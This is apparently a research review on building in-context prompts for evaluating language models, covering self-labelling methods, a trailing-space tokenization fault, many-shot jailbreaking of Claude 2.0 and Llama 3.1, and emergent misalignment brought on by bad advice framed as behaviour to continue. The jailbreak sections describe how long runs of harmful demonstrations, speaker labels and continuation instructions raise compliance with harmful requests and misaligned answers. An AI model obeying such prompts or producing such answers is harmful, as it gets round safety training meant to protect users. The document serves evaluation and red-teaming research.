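Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with two pairs of opposing claims. One pair is about whether lying or honesty is more harmless, and the other is about whether cheating on software tests or writing correct code is more harmless. Exactly one claim in each pair can be true, so there are four possible sets of labels. The set in which honesty and correct code are more harmless scores highest, because the model's existing concept of harmlessness makes each of those labels easy to predict from the other. The set in which honesty and cheating are more harmless has no contradictions either, but its labels predict one another poorly.

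The number of possible sets doubles with every example, so ICM can't check them all. It starts with eight randomly labelled examples and then repeats these steps:

1. Choose an example and give it the label that the model finds most probable, given the current labels.
2. If this creates a contradiction, try the consistent labels for the conflicting pair and keep the best-scoring ones.
3. Keep the change if the score rises. If the score falls by d, keep the change with probability exp(−d/T).

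T starts at 10 and shrinks as the search goes on. At first, the search has about a 61% chance of keeping a change that lowers the score by 5. After 1,000 rounds, the chance is about 2%. The search can also return to examples it has already labelled, so it can correct the random labels it started with. In a test on TruthfulQA in which all the starting labels were wrong, accuracy fell only moderately.

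Fine-tuning on ICM's labels worked nearly as well as fine-tuning on gold ones. Llama 3.1 8B scored 77.0% on GSM8K with ICM's labels and 78.1% with gold labels. Llama 3.1 70B scored 90.9% and 92.0% respectively on TruthfulQA. On Alpaca, it scored 68.0% with ICM's labels and 65.5% with labels from human annotators.

In a second comparison, Wen and colleagues randomly flipped some gold labels until they were exactly as accurate as ICM's labels. ICM's labels did substantially better in many-shot prompts, so the kind of error matters as well as the number. Mistakes that fit how the model interprets the task seem to reduce performance less than random ones. Similarly, rationales that a model wrote itself can still help when their answers are wrong.

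Self-generated labels can't convey a rule that the model would not guess. Wen and colleagues built a dataset of poem pairs in which the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. The prompt asked only which poem was better, and ICM did no better than chance. The model needed demonstrations to learn what "better" meant, but its own labels could only reflect its existing preferences in poetry.

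### Reusing the model's predictions as labels

ICM combines several ideas, and a simpler method might do as well. In *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested ICM's components separately on the same four datasets. They used the Llama 3.1 8B base model for GSM8K and the 70B base model for the others.

The first experiments used random labels, and the results differed greatly between datasets. On Alpaca, a prompt with one randomly labelled demonstration clearly beat a prompt with none and scored within a point of a prompt with several gold-labelled ones. Four randomly labelled demonstrations added about 10 points on GSM8K and 13 on TruthfulQA. But accuracy on GSM8K never passed about 61% with random labels, while 16 gold-labelled demonstrations raised it to about 68%. On Gender, random labels did significantly worse than no demonstrations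 at all.

The distinction between format and task may explain part of this. Each Alpaca prompt states the claim to judge, that one response is "more helpful and harmless" than the other, so the demonstrations mainly have to show that the answer is "True" or "False". A GSM8K prompt gives a question, a worked solution and a claim for the model to judge as true or false, but it doesn't specify whether a right answer reached by faulty steps counts, which correct labels can show. On Gender, Llama scored about 75% without demonstrations and 78% with many gold ones, so the format needed little explanation and random labels could do little except mislead the model.

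Using one random label worked on Alpaca, but it may not be a safe baseline elsewhere. Dikaios and colleagues tested models on language inference with one demonstration and found that accuracy depended on the demonstration's label. On one dataset, the small model Phi-4 gave nearly every question the same answer.

Shrivastava and colleagues next tried to close the gap between random and gold labels by bootstrapping, which means reusing a model's predictions as its next set of labels. Their version for prompts had three steps:

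1. The model labels a set of examples without seeing any demonstrations.
2. It labels examples again, this time with eight of its own labelled examples in each prompt.
3. The researchers put 128 examples with these second-round labels into the final prompt.

On TruthfulQA, each round brought accuracy closer to the gold-label result. On GSM8K, accuracy didn't rise much until there had been at least two rounds. Results on Alpaca hardly changed, because random labels already worked about as well as gold ones. On Gender, one round was enough to match gold labels. More rounds or demonstrations added at most 1–2 points, and starting from random labels instead of the model's first predictions made little difference.

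The researchers also tried keeping only the 64 most confident "True" labels and the 64 most confident "False" labels from 512 predictions. This helped on TruthfulQA after one round but added little after two.

Bootstrapping is therefore a much better default than random labels for an evaluator who has plenty of questions but no answers, and it takes only two extra passes over the examples. In *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) offer a theoretical reason why its results come close to ICM's. They show that both methods approximately search for a set of answers to which the model assigns high joint probability, ICM explicitly and bootstrapping by labelling each example in light of earlier labels.

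Bootstrapped labels worked less well than gold labels when gold labels were plentiful. With more than ten times as many training examples on GSM8K and Alpaca, fine-tuning on gold labels gained about 10 points. The self-labelling methods gained less, usually nothing, and some runs fell to 50–55%, close to guessing. These fine-tuning results don't show that the same would happen in a long prompt.

### Trouble reproducing ICM

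Shrivastava and colleagues could not reproduce ICM's results with the code Wen and colleagues had released. On Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75%, then collapsed to about 46% before the search had labelled all 256 examples. On Gender, it reached about 65%, then drifted down to 60%. Wen and colleagues confirmed that the settings matched their own, and other researchers reported similar problems.

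Stopping the search at its peak would not be a fair solution, because finding the peak requires gold labels and the method is meant for cases where nobody has them. This leaves ICM's published scores in doubt, though it doesn't show that they were wrong. Wen and colleagues had repeated their experiments several times, and one of them replicated the findings on a different model with separate code.

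ICM is also slow. To check each new label, it recomputes the probability of every label in the set, so labelling n examples takes at least about n²/2 runs of the model, or roughly 33,000 runs for 256 examples and 500,000 for 1,000. Labelling 256 examples with Llama 3.1 70B took hours on four high-end processors, while bootstrapping with up to 128 demonstrations labelled 1,000 examples in about 40 minutes.

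A separate problem with TruthfulQA may have inflated the scores of ICM and every other method that enforces consistency. The dataset includes several answers to each question, and the consistency rule uses information about which answers share a gold label. If the model confidently labels one answer false, the rule can then force the correct label onto other answers that the model could not have labeled correctly on their own.

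### A space at the end of the prompt

Shrivastava and colleagues found that the original prompts ended with an unnecessary space. They noticed it because the model's most probable next tokens were mostly numbers, although the answer should have been "True" or "False".

The cause is how tokenizers split text. In Llama's vocabulary, a word usually includes the space before it, so " Paris" is a single token that naturally follows "The capital of France is". If the prompt already ends in a space, " Paris" would produce two spaces in a row. "Paris" without a space would look right, but the model has rarely seen a lone space followed by a word and has often seen one followed by a number. In Shrivastava and colleagues' example, the model continued the sentence with a distance from Spain.

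*Are you going to finish that?* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies the general form of this fault, called the partial token problem. When a prompt ends with "natural language processin", a small Llama model gives the obvious next letter, "g", a probability of only 0.002. In its training text, "processing" was always one token, so the broken-off word is evidence that something else follows. In Chinese, computer code and German compound words, even a prompt that ends at a natural boundary can break a token. Xu and colleagues found that in such cases models typically gave the correct continuation about a thousandth of the probability they gave it when the prompt ended at a token boundary, and that larger models did no better.

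Removing the trailing space improved accuracy slightly for prompts without demonstrations and more for prompts with random labels, possibly because the space had made the final question differ from the demonstrations. In a demonstration, "is True" contains the token " True", which includes the space. If the final question already ended with a separate space token, the model could not repeat this pattern exactly. With the faulty prompt, the model still preferred " True" and " False", which add a second space, over the same words without one, which fits this explanation.

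This kind of fault lowers scores with demonstrations more than it lowers the baseline, so demonstrations look less useful than they are. It also complicates the comparison with ICM, whose published scores came from the faulty format and might have been higher with the corrected prompt.

The problem mainly concerns base models. *SuperBPE* (2025) notes that it does not arise in chat models that separate the user's text from the response with special tokens. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) describes a simple remedy for base models, in which the lm-eval testing software moves any final space from the prompt to the start of the answer it scores. An evaluator can also print the ten most probable next tokens before a test. If none of them could begin a valid answer, the layout needs fixing before a low score is evidence about the model.

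### When something other than truth stands out

Shrivastava and colleagues' datasets suited self-labelling because they had roughly equal numbers of true and false claims, each claim had a definite answer, and the text had no other prominent feature that a model might label instead of truth. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, removed these advantages one at a time. They compared random-label prompts, bootstrapped-label prompts, prompts without demonstrations, and methods that read the answer from a model's internal activity.

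In one test, Llama 3.1 8B chose between a correct and an incorrect solution to each GSM8K problem. The researchers added a line attributing one of the two answers, chosen at random, to a professor. This lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 points. For most methods, adding punctuation to one solution changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and changing the verb tense changed it by less than 2. An irrelevant feature therefore hurt accuracy more when it offered a plausible reason to prefer an answer.

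Bootstrapping alone can't remove this kind of error. If the model agrees with the professor in the first round, its labels become demonstrations of agreeing with the professor in the second. Gold labels would contradict the professor in about half of the demonstrations, because the professor is wrong half the time.

Another test used political statements from a fact-checking website. When the prompt asked whether a statement was left-wing, every method produced labels that mostly tracked political leaning. When it asked whether the statement was factually correct, the labels still tracked political leaning more closely than truth for every method except some combinations of internal probes. On comments from news sites, bootstrapping was the only method whose labels tracked sexual explicitness more closely than toxicity when the prompt asked about explicitness.

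Imbalanced example sets also caused problems. Canavan and colleagues asked the models to identify malicious sequences of computer commands, using example sets in which 99% or 100% of the sequences were safe. They measured how often a method ranked a random malicious sequence as more suspicious than a random safe one, where guessing gives 50%. No method that relied on these examples exceeded 75%. Evaluators looking for a rare behaviour are likely to have similarly imbalanced examples.

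The model's confidence is of little help in detecting such failures. When the researchers mixed mathematics problems with political opinions that have no correct answer, the model given bootstrapped prompts separated right from wrong mathematics well but was about as confident about the opinions. Since self-labelling is most useful where nobody has the answers, an evaluator could miss the failure. A few dozen gold-labelled examples would expose it, if they were kept out of the prompt and chosen so that the correct label differs from the one the suspected rival feature would predict.

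### Ambiguous and identifying demonstrations

Even gold labels can leave the task ambiguous. Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*, give the example of a prompt that pairs Japan with Tokyo and France with Paris, then asks about the United States. Both pairs fit "country to capital" and "country to largest city", so the answer could be Washington or New York. Pairing Australia with Sydney and Turkey with Istanbul rules out capitals, because these pairs fit only the largest-city rule.

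Tong and colleagues tested this with countries and their sports. They built one pool of ten ambiguous pairs, in which several rules could link the country to the sport, and a second pool of ten identifying pairs, each with a distinctive national or traditional sport. They used the same final questions with both pools. The table shows accuracy by the number of demonstrations.

| Model | Demonstrations | 2 | 4 | 8 |
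|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | Ambiguous | 12.2% | 15.1% | 16.4% |
| Qwen3-30B | Identifying | 17.6% | 41.0% | 55.9% |
| Qwen3-235B | Ambiguous | 26.5% | 26.7% | 20.2% |
| Qwen3-235B | Identifying | 42.1% | 54.2% | 60.2% |

Going from two demonstrations to eight barely helped with the ambiguous pool but helped a lot with the identifying pool. The effect was smaller when the task was to name a person linked to a company. With eight demonstrations, Qwen3-235B scored 64.8% with the ambiguous pool and 84.5% with the identifying one. All the prompts for a condition used the same ten pairs, so these gaps could partly reflect the particular countries and companies in each pool.

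A second experiment used arithmetic to control the ambiguity exactly. The model had to work out whether a hidden rule was addition, subtraction or multiplication, with every result replaced by its remainder after division by 17. The pair (0, 0) gives 0 under all three rules, so repeating it provides no evidence. Other pairs give three different results. The true rule was addition, and each demonstration showed its result 95% of the time and one of the 16 other numbers otherwise. The average evidence from one identifying demonstration against a rival rule is then

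(0.95 − 0.05/16) × ln(0.95 ÷ (0.05/16)) ≈ 5.41 nats

which corresponds to multiplying the odds in favour of addition by about 220. If only a share λ of the demonstrations are identifying, the average evidence per demonstration is 5.41λ.

Tong and colleagues then trained small networks on the task. The networks' error was 1.4% with 16 demonstrations, all identifying, and 4.8% with 64 demonstrations, of which about 16 were identifying. The networks did worse with the ambiguous demonstrations included, even though these contained no evidence for a wrong rule.

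The same question arises when demonstrations show a behaviour instead of a label. Suppose all 128 kelvin demonstrations come from laboratory questions. They fit both "always give temperatures in kelvin" and "use kelvin in scientific contexts". A model that then gives the temperature of a bath in Celsius may have followed the second rule. Adding demonstrations about weather and cooking would distinguish the two rules, but adding more laboratory questions would not.

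## Demonstrations written by a helpful-only model: topic match, diversity and dialogue format

The topics that demonstrations cover may affect whether a model carries a behaviour over to a new topic. Anil and colleagues measured this on Claude 2.0, using behaviours that its safety training was meant to prevent. They also changed the labels that mark who is speaking. Their findings are now dated, because Anthropic already had mitigations in place when Anil and colleagues announced the results in April 2024, and some current models show no effect of this kind. But the study is still one of the few that varied topic, diversity and layout in prompts with more than a hundred demonstrations of a behaviour the model would otherwise refuse.

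### Why the demonstrations came from a helpful-only model

A many-shot test of a behaviour the model normally refuses needs hundreds of answers that show that behaviour. The tested model can't supply them because its safety training would make it decline to write most of them. People could write the answers by hand, but that would be slow. Anil and colleagues used a helpful-only model, which isn't trained to refuse.

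This model wrote about 2,500 questions, with answers, in each of four categories. The researchers removed duplicates and checked 200 questions per category by hand. In a separate test, the model wrote insulting replies to 568 harmless questions that people had asked. A third test used yes-or-no questions about personality traits, whose answers are so short that it hardly matters who wrote them.

The researchers had Claude 2.0 itself judge whether each answer was a refusal, after showing it about a dozen hand-labelled examples. Its judgements were about 98% accurate on 2,000 answers that people had labelled. The table shows how often the tested model complied when the demonstrations and the final question came from the same category.

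| Demonstrations | Violence and hate | Deception | Discrimination | Regulated goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| 8 | 0.4% | 1.2% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| 16 | 0.0% | 5.9% | 2.0% | 0.4% |
| 32 | 3.9% | 18.4% | 8.2% | 11.7% |
| 64 | 13.7% | 36.7% | 33.2% | 31.3% |
| 128 | 28.9% | 51.2% | 64.5% | 39.8% |
| 205 | 39.1% | 72.7% | 67.6% | 57.4% |

An evaluator who stopped at 16 demonstrations would have reported almost no compliance with requests about regulated goods, but the model complied more than half the time when given 205.

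The researchers gave no error bars because they preferred to use a fixed computing budget on more datasets. Every rate in the table is a multiple of 1/256, which suggests 256 answers per cell and a standard error of at most about three percentage points. The large differences are therefore well outside sampling noise.

The rows are not independent, because for each final question the researchers drew one long list of demonstrations and made the shorter prompts by dropping demonstrations from the start. Every row therefore uses the same final questions, so differences between rows more clearly reflect the number of demonstrations, but one unusual draw can affect several rows.

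### The source was never tested separately

The main experiments and appendices don't compare two sources of demonstrations while keeping everything else fixed, so they don't measure the effect of using a helpful-only model. The closest thing to a comparison is a replication that a separate part of the team ran with its own code on 200 requests from HarmBench, a public benchmark. This group took its demonstrations from other models' answers in HarmBench's published results. With 128 demonstrations, Claude 2.0 complied with 31% of the requests, near the low end of the 29–64% in the table above. But the questions, the classifier and the mix of topics had changed too, so the source of the demonstrations may not have affected the result.

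A proper test would change only who wrote the answers, keeping the questions, their order and the layout the same. Who wrote them may matter, since models often did better on reasoning tasks with rationales they had written themselves than with those from the dataset. If a developer's helpful-only model writes much like its safety-trained one, the developer may get stronger results than an outside evaluator who has to use another source. In *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that topic and diversity made little difference on Llama and Qwen models. They suggest their results may differ from those of Anil and colleagues because they used public datasets instead of newly generated examples.

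The source of the demonstrations also affects what the negative log-likelihood (NLL) measures. Anil and colleagues draw the demonstrations from a distribution D, and the final questions with their stated answers from a distribution D\*. In most of their experiments, D and D\* are the same, so each added demonstration shows the model more of the stated answers' style, including their typical length and phrasing. The NLL can therefore fall because the model predicts that style better, as well as because it has become more likely to comply.

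The two measures diverged widely in the insult test. The mean NLL of a complete stated reply was 100 nats or more over much of the range, and 100 nats corresponds to a probability of about 10⁻⁴³. Yet with only about 8 demonstrations, Claude 2.0 was insulting in over half of its sampled replies. This is possible because many different replies count as insulting, and each NLL measures the probability of only one. An evaluator can therefore use NLL to compare two compositions on the same stated answers, but not to estimate how often a model will give a certain kind of reply. To check for style learning, the evaluator could also track the NLL of harmless answers by the same writer. If those answers become more likely at the same pace, the demonstrations may be teaching mostly style.

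### Demonstrations from other topics

To test topic match, Anil and colleagues made D and D\* different. All the final questions were about deception, and the demonstrations came from one of three places:

- deception itself, as the baseline
- discrimination only
- every category except deception

Demonstrations drawn only from the discrimination category failed to elicit the behaviour. The broad set worked about as well as the on-topic baseline, even though it contained nothing from the deception category. An evaluator with only the discrimination set would have reported a null result for a behaviour that Claude 2.0 showed 73% of the time with 205 on-topic demonstrations.

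Anil and colleagues read this as evidence that diversity helps. But a lack of variety can't fully explain why the discrimination set failed, because the on-topic set also came from a single category and it worked. The discrimination set was also off topic, and the broad set, besides being more varied, was more likely to include something close to deception.

It is hard to tell how close the topics were, because the paper's lists of categories don't agree. The results cover violence and hate, deception, discrimination and regulated goods. The description of the question set instead lists abusive or fraudulent content and has no separate category for discrimination. Fraud is closely related to deception, so if the broad set included fraud, a few demonstrations on that topic may have produced most of the effect.

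The discrimination set may also have failed partly because its answers took a different form. The paper prints one sample answer per category, and the discrimination sample is a continuous argument, while the other three are numbered steps. This is weak evidence, since there is only one sample per category.

An evaluator can use the kelvin habit to separate these explanations harmlessly. Suppose all the final questions are about baths. The evaluator builds three narrow sets of 120 demonstrations each, about weather, cooking and metalwork, and a mixed set with 40 from each topic. If the mixed set does better than all three narrow ones, variety probably helps. If it only matches the best of them, say cooking, the nearest topic may be enough. A prompt with just the 40 cooking demonstrations would then show whether the other 80 added anything.

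The result for deception was also more favourable than those for most other categories. In an appendix, Anil and colleagues left out each of the four categories in turn and tested the model on the missing one. The broad off-topic sets were weaker than on-topic ones in most categories, although their success rates rose steadily with more demonstrations. The appendix has no narrow sets, so the finding that a narrow off-topic set fails is based on one pair of categories.

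The HarmBench replication supports topic match more than diversity. Choosing demonstrations from the same category as the final question raised the rate, especially in shorter prompts, even though these sets were less varied than random ones. Some requests appeared more than once because HarmBench has too few per category to fill a long prompt. Anil and colleagues nevertheless cite the replication as support for the importance of diversity.

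In the same replication, the categories with the lowest rates also had the fewest distinct requests, so they supplied the fewest demonstrations to the randomly drawn prompts. The researchers therefore advise against treating a low rate in one category as evidence that the model resists requests of that type. Evaluators who report results by category should count how many demonstrations each category contributed.

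### Redundant demonstrations

Variety among demonstrations might help for the same reason it helps in survey sampling. Patients at the same medical practice tend to resemble one another, so 256 patients from one practice give less information about patients in general than 256 from different practices. *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices* notes that measuring more than one person from a group has no advantage if all its members are identical.

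The usual correction is the design effect, which *Type I error control for cluster randomized trials* gives as (n − 1)r + 1. Here n is the number of observations in a group, and r is the share of the total variation that comes from differences between groups. Dividing n by the design effect gives the number of independent observations that would carry about as much information:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

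The next table applies this to n demonstrations from one topic.

| Demonstrations | r = 0.01 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 13.9 | 6.4 | 2.9 |
| 64 | 39.3 | 8.8 | 3.2 |
| 256 | 72.1 | 9.7 | 3.3 |
| 1,024 | 91.2 | 9.9 | 3.3 |

With a correlation of 0.1, 256 demonstrations from one topic carry about as much evidence as 10 independent ones, and adding more from that topic cannot raise the effective number above 10. Adding topics helps much more. If 255 demonstrations are split evenly among three unrelated topics, the design effect applies within each group of 85, and the effective number is 255 / (1 + 84 × 0.1), or about 27.

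This is an illustration, not an empirical law. None of these studies estimated r for a set of demonstrations, and the value 0.1 is arbitrary.

The illustration suggests why a narrow set can work on its own topic and fail on another. The formula applies to conclusions about a wider population drawn from a few groups. For a conclusion about one practice, what its patients have in common is useful information. Similarly, 200 demonstrations about deception are good evidence of how to answer another question about deception, but 200 about discrimination don't show whether the behaviour extends beyond discrimination.

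A simplified model in the paper by Anil and colleagues offers a possible link between this formula and what happens inside a language model. In it, the end of each demonstration holds a summary of that demonstration, and one attention head averages the n summaries before the language model answers. If the demonstrations are independent draws, random differences between them cancel out, and the gap between the expected success rate and its limit shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

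Extending this to correlated demonstrations is straightforward. The variance of the average is then proportional to

(1 + (n − 1)r) / n

which falls toward r instead of zero as n grows. The average settles on whatever is typical of that topic, and more demonstrations can't move it closer to what is typical of the behaviour across topics.

Anil and colleagues left testing the averaging model to future work. Their classification experiments gave more support to a lookup mechanism, in which the language model finds the demonstrations most relevant to the final question. Under lookup, a broad set of demonstrations would help mainly by including a close match, and the effective number would be a poor guide.

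Evidence from ordinary tasks is limited to short prompts. Xiao and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B on reading comprehension with 1 to 10 demonstrations and found that methods favouring diversity kept their advantage over methods based only on similarity as the number grew. They believe sets chosen for similarity become more redundant as they get larger, but they did not measure redundancy directly. Ten demonstrations are also too few to show where the advantage would end.

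### Speaker labels and the height of the curve

The study's standard prompts resembled a conversation, with a label before each user or assistant turn. On the insult test, Anil and colleagues tried three other layouts, swapping the two labels, translating them into another language, or replacing them with "Question" and "Answer". The original April 2024 version of the paper is less clear about the translation, because there they describe translating the dialogues, which would be a much larger change.

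All three changes substantially shifted the height of the NLL curve but hardly altered its slope. In the power law, they changed the scale factor C and left the exponent a almost the same.

A test at a single number of demonstrations can't tell these two apart. Suppose layout A gives a mean NLL of 4.2 with 64 demonstrations and layout B gives 5.6. Layout B might be learning more slowly, or it might just have started higher. A second measurement helps. If the curve has no floor (K = 0), the exponent is

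a = ln(NLL₁ / NLL₂) / ln(n₂ / n₁)

If A scored 6.0 and B scored 8.0 with 16 demonstrations, both exponents are about 0.26. The model then learns at the same rate with either layout, but it needs about three times as many demonstrations with layout B to reach any given NLL. It would reach an NLL of 4.2 with roughly 196 demonstrations in layout B. If K might not be zero, the evaluator needs to test at least a third prompt length to estimate it.

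In a follow-up experiment, Anil and colleagues used 1,000 ordinary conversations to find a direction in a model's internal activity that separates the user's label from the assistant's. They then replaced the labels in other conversations with unrelated words such as "banana" and "orange". Over the first few exchanges, the activity at the new labels came to resemble that at the normal ones. This suggests that the model uses context to identify which word stands for which speaker, and a very short prompt provides less context for doing so.

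### The 2025 replication on Llama 3.1 8B

Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, found the same power-law pattern on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a much smaller open model. They used up to 48 demonstrations because the context window in their set-up held only 8,192 tokens. The replication was not fully independent, since Panickssery had also worked on the original study, but it did use three additional question sets.

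Their results on speaker labels were less uniform. They replaced the standard labels with unfamiliar ones that varied from prompt to prompt. On three sets of harmful questions, this made the curve significantly flatter. On the insult questions, which came from the original study, the slope was the same with both kinds of label, with the logarithm of the average NLL per token falling by 0.013 each time the number of demonstrations doubled.

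The two studies therefore agree about the slope on the one dataset they share. Anil and colleagues tested layout only on insults, so their finding that layout does not affect the slope may not hold for other behaviours, even on Claude 2.0.

The slope on insults is also very shallow, so the height of the curve is especially important. If a change of layout raised the curve by 0.052 on the same scale, it would take 16 times as many demonstrations (four doublings) to make up the difference.

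Ackerman and Panickssery also measured rates with the longest prompts, which had 48 demonstrations for most question sets and 28 for one. Two language models judged 100 answers in each condition. The ranges show where the judges disagreed.

| Question set | Inappropriate answers, standard labels | Inappropriate answers, unfamiliar labels |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful questions, first set | 44–46% | 1% |
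| Harmful questions, second set | 29% | 0% |
| Harmful questions, third set | 21–22% | 0% |
| Insults | 96–97% | 54–73% |

On the second and third sets, an evaluator who used only the unfamiliar labels would have found no inappropriate answers among 100, even though the same model gave them more than 20% of the time with the standard labels.

Ackerman and Panickssery suspect that the model was too small to make sense of the new labels, and expect that changing the labels would protect larger models less. This would fit the results on Claude 2.0, where changing the labels shifted the insult curve in the opposite direction. Model size alone doesn't explain why the slope on insults stayed the same on Llama. One possibility, which neither study tested, is that a model can pick up a rude tone without knowing who is speaking, but has to recognise which speaker is the assistant in order to comply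 with a request.

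## The same text shown as behaviour to continue or as documents to read

Changing the speaker labels still leaves the demonstrations looking like a conversation. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, made a larger change by showing models the same bad advice either as an assistant's past answers or as excerpts from documents. They then measured how it affected answers to unrelated questions. Most of their prompts had eight examples, but they also tested up to 64 on Gemini 3.1 Pro and 128 on some open models.

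Examples of bad behaviour in one narrow field can make a model give harmful answers in general, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment and first saw after fine-tuning. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security flaws. The trained model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time to a set of questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, while the original model never did. Training on the same code did not have this effect when the users in the training data had asked for insecure code, for example for teaching, so the context around the examples mattered as well as their content.

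According to a referee's report in the journal's *Peer Review File*, emergent misalignment did not appear when the insecure code was in the prompt instead of the training data. Afonin and colleagues later produced it with other narrow examples in the prompt, and Liu and colleagues build on that result. The early null result therefore did not hold for prompts in general, although the later work used different examples and models.

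### Ten pairs of prompts with identical answers

Liu and colleagues took their examples from public datasets of risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports. In each field they drew ten non-overlapping sets of eight examples and used each set in two prompts. The demonstration version paired each answer with a user's question and ended where the assistant's next answer would begin. The document version left out the users' questions and presented the same answers, word for word and in the same order, as excerpts to consult.

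Both versions used the same 64 final questions, mostly about values, wishes and everyday problems. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered each question once per prompt, which gave 640 answers for each version in each field. Claude Opus 4.8 scored every answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence. Incoherent answers stayed in the total and counted as not misaligned.

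Some of the 64 questions touched on money or physical risk, so the researchers also reported results for the 35 that were unrelated to either.

| Field | Final questions | Demonstrations | Documents | Gap in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | All 64 | 30.6% | 0.6% | 30.0 (19.8 to 41.1) |
| Finance | 35 unrelated | 28.6% | 1.1% | 27.4 (14.9 to 41.4) |
| Sports | All 64 | 32.3% | 0.8% | 31.6 (22.0 to 41.6) |
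| Sports | 35 unrelated | 31.4% | 1.4% | 30.0 (17.7 to 43.1) |

The gap barely shrank on the unrelated questions, so the advice did spread beyond its own field, though not to every question. Demonstrations raised the rate on 21 of the 35 unrelated questions in finance and 22 in sports. A test with a single final question would have had about a 40% chance of using one where the demonstrations made no difference.

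Pairing the prompts makes the comparison more convincing. In both fields, all ten sets showed a gap favouring demonstrations over documents. If framing had no effect, each gap would be equally likely to favour either one, and the chance of all ten favouring the same framing in either field would be 2/2¹⁰, or about 0.2%.

The gap varied between sets, from 11 to 41 points in finance and from 20 to 44 in sports. Some of this variation is sampling noise, since each set had only 64 answers per version. Noise alone could spread ten equally effective sets over a range of up to about 18 points, so the sets probably differ, but by less than these ranges suggest. A test that used only the weakest finance set would have found about a third of the average effect.

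To check the judge, two people labelled 320 answers without knowing which prompt had produced them, and agreed on 98%. After a third rater settled the disagreements, the human labels put the rate of misaligned answers with demonstrations at 31.3% in finance and 26.3% in sports, compared with the judge's 27.5% and 26.3%. With documents, the human rates were 0% and 1.3%. The judge flagged 85% of the answers that people considered misaligned and rarely flagged others.

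The judge did much worse in some of the follow-up experiments described below. One person rated 80 answers from those experiments, deliberately chosen to include many difficult cases. The rater agreed with the judge on all 14 answers it had marked as misaligned and found 20 more that it had missed. All 20 came from prompts that pushed the model to continue the bad advice, so the judge's rates for such prompts are probably too low. The rater found no misaligned answers from neutral prompts, which supports the judge's results for those.

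### Which part of the format matters

Unlike demonstrations, documents have a heading, lack the question-and-answer layout, and don't leave a place for the next answer. To separate the effects of these features, Liu and colleagues presented one set of eight financial examples in eight formats and collected 128 answers for each.

| Format | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 37.5% |
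| Documents | 0.0% |
| Documents without the heading | 0.0% |
| Questions and answers, labelled as bad examples | 0.0% |
| Questions and answers, labelled as other people's cases | 0.8% |
| Log of the assistant's answers | 3.9% |
| Log of the assistant's answers, with an instruction to continue the pattern | 52.3% |
| Documents, with the same instruction | 68.0% |

Removing the heading made no difference, and the question-and-answer layout had almost no effect when a label described the examples as bad or as someone else's. The rate rose only when the prompt presented the advice as behaviour to continue. An explicit instruction to continue it raised the rate more than ordinary demonstrations did, even when the advice came in documents.

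The researchers also tried four layouts with 35 new questions from test sets designed to bring out character traits. None of the prompts in this comparison included an explicit instruction to continue. The gap between demonstrations and documents was 53–58 points in finance and 51–68 in sports. These gaps are larger than in the main experiment because the questions are more provocative. Documents about sports produced 11.4% misaligned answers when laid out as a plain transcript, but documents produced none in the other seven combinations of layout and field. Small details of layout can therefore matter occasionally, even when the framing is neutral.

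### Bad content and an instruction to continue it

The instruction to continue the pattern might lower alignment scores whatever the examples contain. To test this, Liu and colleagues tried bad advice and safe advice separately, each framed either as neutral documents or as documents with the instruction. Their first safe examples were about half as long as the bad ones, so they rewrote the safe ones to bring the lengths within two words of each other.

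Controlling for length was worthwhile because *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good training examples seemed to remove emergent misalignment almost at once, but that differences in response length largely explained the result.

The table shows the length-matched results on the 35 unrelated questions, with 70 answers per cell.

| Content | Framing | Finance | Sports |
|---|---|---|---|
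| Safe | Neutral | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Bad | Neutral | 0.0% | 1.4% |
| Safe | To be continued | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Bad | To be continued | 54.3% | 54.3% |

Changing one factor at a time would have missed almost all of this effect. With safe content and neutral framing, the rate is 0%. Changing only the content to bad advice leaves it at 0% in finance and raises it to 1.4% in sports, while changing only the framing leaves it at 0%. Adding these separate effects would predict a rate of at most 1.4% when both factors change, but the measured rate was 54.3%.

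The difference is called an interaction, and for finance it is

(bad, continued − bad, neutral) − (safe, continued − safe, neutral)
= (54.3 − 0.0) − (0.0 − 0.0) = 54.3 points

In sports it is 52.9 points. Avoiding the mistake with two factors only requires testing one more combination. Three factors with two settings each have eight combinations, and changing one factor at a time covers only four. The same problem could affect other choices of composition, such as speaker labels and topic.

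Liu and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary instruction-following would also produce this interaction. A model told to continue a pattern of reckless advice should give reckless advice, and one told to continue a safe pattern should not. Instruction-following is a weaker explanation for the gap between plain demonstrations and documents because those prompts contain no such instruction, though the space left for an answer arguably implies one.

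Gemini gave misaligned answers even without examples. When a prompt only described a misaligned character, its rate of misaligned answers was 68.8% in a finance experiment, compared with 41.4% for demonstrations. In sports the rates were 42.2% and 23.4%. A description of a safe character produced no misaligned answers. If a set of demonstrations fails to bring out a behaviour, describing it directly is therefore a quick second test.

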